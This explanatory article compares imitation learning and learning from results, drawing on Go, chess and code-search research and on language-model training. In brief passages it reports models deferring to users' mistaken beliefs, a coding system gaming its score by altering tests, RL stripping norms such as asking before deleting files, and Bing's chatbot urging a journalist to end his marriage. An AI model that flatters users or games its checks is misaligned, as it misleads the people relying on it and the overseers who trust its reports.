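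The evidence is weaker for "delve". In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, readers seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other overused words. The word was already known as a sign of AI writing, which may have put them off.

When a model agrees with a user's misconception, it may have inherited the false belief from its training text, while its habit of deferring to users may come largely from raters. Better information about whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis would help correct the belief, but a model that has learned to agree with users would still agree with the next one who is wrong about something else. Developers can tell the two problems apart by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion included. If the model gives the false answer both times, it has probably learned the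 false belief. If it answers the neutral question correctly but gives the false answer when the user suggests it, it is deferring to the user.

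## How does learning from people compare with learning from results?

Board games allow a cleaner comparison than code or medicine because the rules determine who won. Researchers can train one network to predict people's moves and another to win, then test both networks on both tasks.

### Two ways to learn Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks with the same design. One learned to predict moves from games that amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server. The other belonged to AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

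AlphaGo Zero's network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores what could happen next, concentrating on promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of that result, p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search spent on that move. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers small.

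The middle term is the same cross-entropy that pretraining minimises. For the human-trained network, Silver and colleagues kept the formula but set π(a) to 1 for the move the person had played and 0 for every other move, and gave the result of the game much less weight. Both networks therefore learned by matching moves. But the human games did not improve during training, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search improved along with its network, and the results of its games kept correcting its estimates.

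On a set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-play network 49.0%, but the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of the moves. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but in their table its error is larger (0.207 against 0.177).

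After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That earlier version had first learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0, so starting with imitation did not limit it to human-level play. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed features of the board position, so the human games may not explain the difference.

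### Human openings that self-play found and dropped

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero found five common ones without seeing a human game. After 47 hours of training, the joseki it played most often was a corner invasion that is also common among professionals. It later switched to a variation that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

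We would expect learning from results to treat custom this way. Self-play arrived at some human sequences because they work, and dropped some of them when it found others that worked better for the program. A dropped joseki isn't necessarily a mistake, since two sequences may be almost equally good and the program may settle on either.

Some beginners' mistakes also appeared without being inherited from people. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples to learn from, yet after three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do.

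Professional Go players have adopted openings from programs trained by self-play, so a network that imitates their recent games also learns indirectly from self-play. *Matilda* (2026) describes a network, made for the open-source Go program KataGo, that predicts the moves that human players of a given strength and era would make. To do this, it needs to learn outdated openings as well as current ones.

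### Chess programs that are meant to make mistakes

Reproducing errors is sometimes the aim. A chess student may want an opponent who errs as people do, and a teacher may want to know which mistakes to expect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks built to play as people do, mistakes included. Each learned from 12 million online games between players in a different 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900.

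The table compares Maia with two strong chess programs. Leela learns from self-play, while the tested version of Stockfish combined search with rules written by experts. The chess figures are for players rated around 1900, and the Go figures are for professionals.

| Game | Program | Main source of its play | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Human-trained network | Human games | 54.3% |
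| Go | AlphaGo Zero, same size | Self-play | 49.0% |
| Chess | Maia 1900 | Human games | 52.9% |
| Chess | Leela, strongest version tested | Self-play | 46.0% |
| Chess | Stockfish, deepest search tested | Expert rules and search | 41.1% |

Each Maia network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. Adding a search, which normally makes a chess program stronger, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. A search finds the flaw in a tempting move, but a player who doesn't see the flaw will still play the move.

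Weakening a strong program does not produce human mistakes either, because human errors follow a specific pattern that a program has to learn. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish could look, it played worse, but its moves did not become more like those of weak players. The strongest versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weaker versions did.

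Maia plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, like the chess networks that outplayed their sources at low temperatures. It should therefore keep mainly the mistakes that many players of the same strength make. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that most of the human biases it examined also appear in Maia's moves, including a preference for captures and checks. But Maia showed no stronger bias against moving pieces backwards than Leela did, although researchers have documented that bias in people.

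Newer networks imitate people more closely. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test. They also used its design in Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points. The same design can thus learn to imitate people or to play well, depending on whether its training examples come from people or from a strong program's games against itself.

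*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a still newer network beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players are very short of time. Scrambling the clock information removed most of the second gain. The comparison favours the newer network because Maia-3's training left out moves made under time pressure, but the scrambling test suggests that a model needs information about the conditions that cause human errors to imitate them accurately.

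### An imitated mistake need not mean ignorance

Maia-2, the version before Maia-3, is a single network that takes the position and the players' ratings as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether a network set to play weakly loses its chess knowledge or just stops acting on it. The team collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move was a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

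Simple classifiers were then trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. They were about 96% accurate on average and did almost equally well at every rating, so the network still represented the threat internally when it chose a move that ignored it.

Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns internal activity into moves and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The earlier layers had not changed, so the knowledge needed for most of these moves must have been available already.

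The test favours this result, since Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could solve at a high rating. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage on other concepts. Even so, the result is more direct evidence than the experiments in which coding models identified flaws in their own programs, because the researchers could inspect and change the network. Correcting an imitated mistake may sometimes require only a small change to how a model uses what it has learned.

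### Searching for better code

Programs can also learn from results outside games, if those results can be measured. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) learned to write low-level code without human examples by treating the task as a game. Each move added an instruction, and the score depended on whether the program worked and how short or fast it was.

One of AlphaDev's targets was a routine for sorting three numbers. A widely used C++ library did this in 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found a way to do it in 17. The human version worked out the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C, even though an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough. The library's maintainers adopted AlphaDev's sorting code, the first change to that part of the library in more than a decade. Later in 2023, the programmer Cassio Neri published a routine for three numbers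 that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines learning from people with learning from results. A language model uses what it learned from human code to suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best-scoring versions go into the model's next prompts. TTT-Discover, a system from early 2026, also trains the language model on its scored attempts during the search.

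Google used AlphaEvolve on a problem similar to choosing a customary constant. To multiply large tables of numbers efficiently, a program has to divide them into blocks, and engineers had written rules for choosing the block sizes. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the calculation 23% faster on average. Jan Kadlec similarly found his numbers for the fast inverse square root by measuring the error instead of keeping the textbook values.

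### Mistakes that come from optimisation

Learning from results produces mistakes of its own. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learns from self-play. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late.

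More calculation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before every move, the attacking program still won 72% of the games. Go experts learned to win the same way without help from a computer.

KataGo can't have copied this weakness from human games, because it did not learn from any. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-play tends to remove only weaknesses that are easy to discover. A program that rarely builds such rings against itself gets little practice defending them.

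The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, which suggests that similar training methods can produce a shared error with no human source.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers could still beat the retrained networks. One of them won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched further. As with inherited errors, practice mainly corrects mistakes in the situations it includes, and nobody knew in advance which situations it needed to include.

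In Go, the score measures exactly what the players want to achieve. But when a score only approximates the goal, a system can also learn to exploit the difference, for example by altering the tests its code has to pass.

### Where do language models' abilities come from?

Most leading language models, like AlphaGo Master, learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the models' ability comes from each stage.

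Those who credit imitation point to how much a model can learn from each example. Pretraining gives the model something to match at every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

Another calculation compares how much pretraining and RL each raise the chance of a right answer. Suppose the answer is one particular sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. An untrained model would have about a 1 in 10²⁵⁰ chance of writing it. If pretraining raises this to 1 in 1,000 and RL raises it to 90%, pretraining contributes about 820 bits and RL about 10.

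The difference in bits is less decisive than it looks, because bits don't measure how useful information is. Much of the 820 bits goes into writing fluent text, which a model needs for wrong answers too. The 10 bits turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Learning the habit of checking one's work may take about as much information as learning a fact about a local bakery, but the habit is useful far more often.

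Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models could solve many of the same problems as their RL versions if given enough attempts, which is more direct evidence for imitation. Models' written reasoning also remains largely readable, although scoring the final answer does not reward readability. If RL had replaced most of what a model learned from people, we might expect the reasoning to look much stranger. But ordinary language may just be a good medium for reasoning, and readable text does not show everything that happens inside the network.

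The opposing view starts from recent gains in coding and mathematics, which RL has driven, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In the essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei accepts that a model has to imitate until it sometimes succeeds, but argues that it should then learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it would otherwise copy. As an example, Wei says that models learn to solve mathematical word problems better through RL than through fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

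Models are now proving theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't be relying only on answers in their training data. But a new proof may still combine methods that the model learned from people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play. No comparable experiment exists for language, where RL normally begins with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because imitation can supply most of what a model knows while RL accounts for most of its recent progress. They disagree more about whether further RL will mainly make models better at choosing among human methods or will produce large bodies of knowledge that people don't have, as self-play did in Go.

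### Human norms are also inherited

If a model still gets most of its abilities from imitation, its behaviour should stay fairly close to the human range. That range includes serious faults. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly had no RL training, urged a married journalist to end the marriage. But human text also contains norms that developers may never think to include in a score, such as asking before deleting someone's files or following an instruction the way its writer obviously meant it. Imitation also keeps a model's reasoning in a language that people can check.

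Reinforcement learning can weaken norms a model inherited from people if following them lowers its score. AlphaGo Zero could safely drop human openings because only winning mattered. Training a coding agent only on whether its tests pass can remove both bad habits that make tests fail and sensible precautions that take time. Removing inherited errors while keeping inherited norms therefore requires a score that covers both.

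On this view, the more a developer relies on RL, the more safety depends on what the score leaves out. Even if imitation still dominates, a small amount of RL may be enough to change what a model tries to achieve. Norms need not all disappear if RL dominates, though, since developers can also reward the norms they can describe and check.

### Tasks without a clear result

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

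METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but METR found that they were still improving exponentially on coding tasks.

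This pattern is easier to explain if RL drives much of the recent progress. People have written a great deal of philosophy, so models' poor judgement of philosophical arguments is more likely due to a shortage of reliable scores than a shortage of text to imitate. But open-ended tasks may also be harder in other ways, such as taking longer or depending on knowledge that experts rarely write down.

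If the explanation is right, inherited errors should last longest in work that nobody can check automatically, because developers have to rely on human examples and on raters, who may share the error. A model could keep a questionable habit from published research, such as testing a new method only against weak alternatives, long after it has stopped making mistakes in school algebra.

The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. A set of rejected papers shows only how agents performed at one time. Agents could be improving quickly on open-ended tasks and still fall short of what reviewers accept. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is widening.
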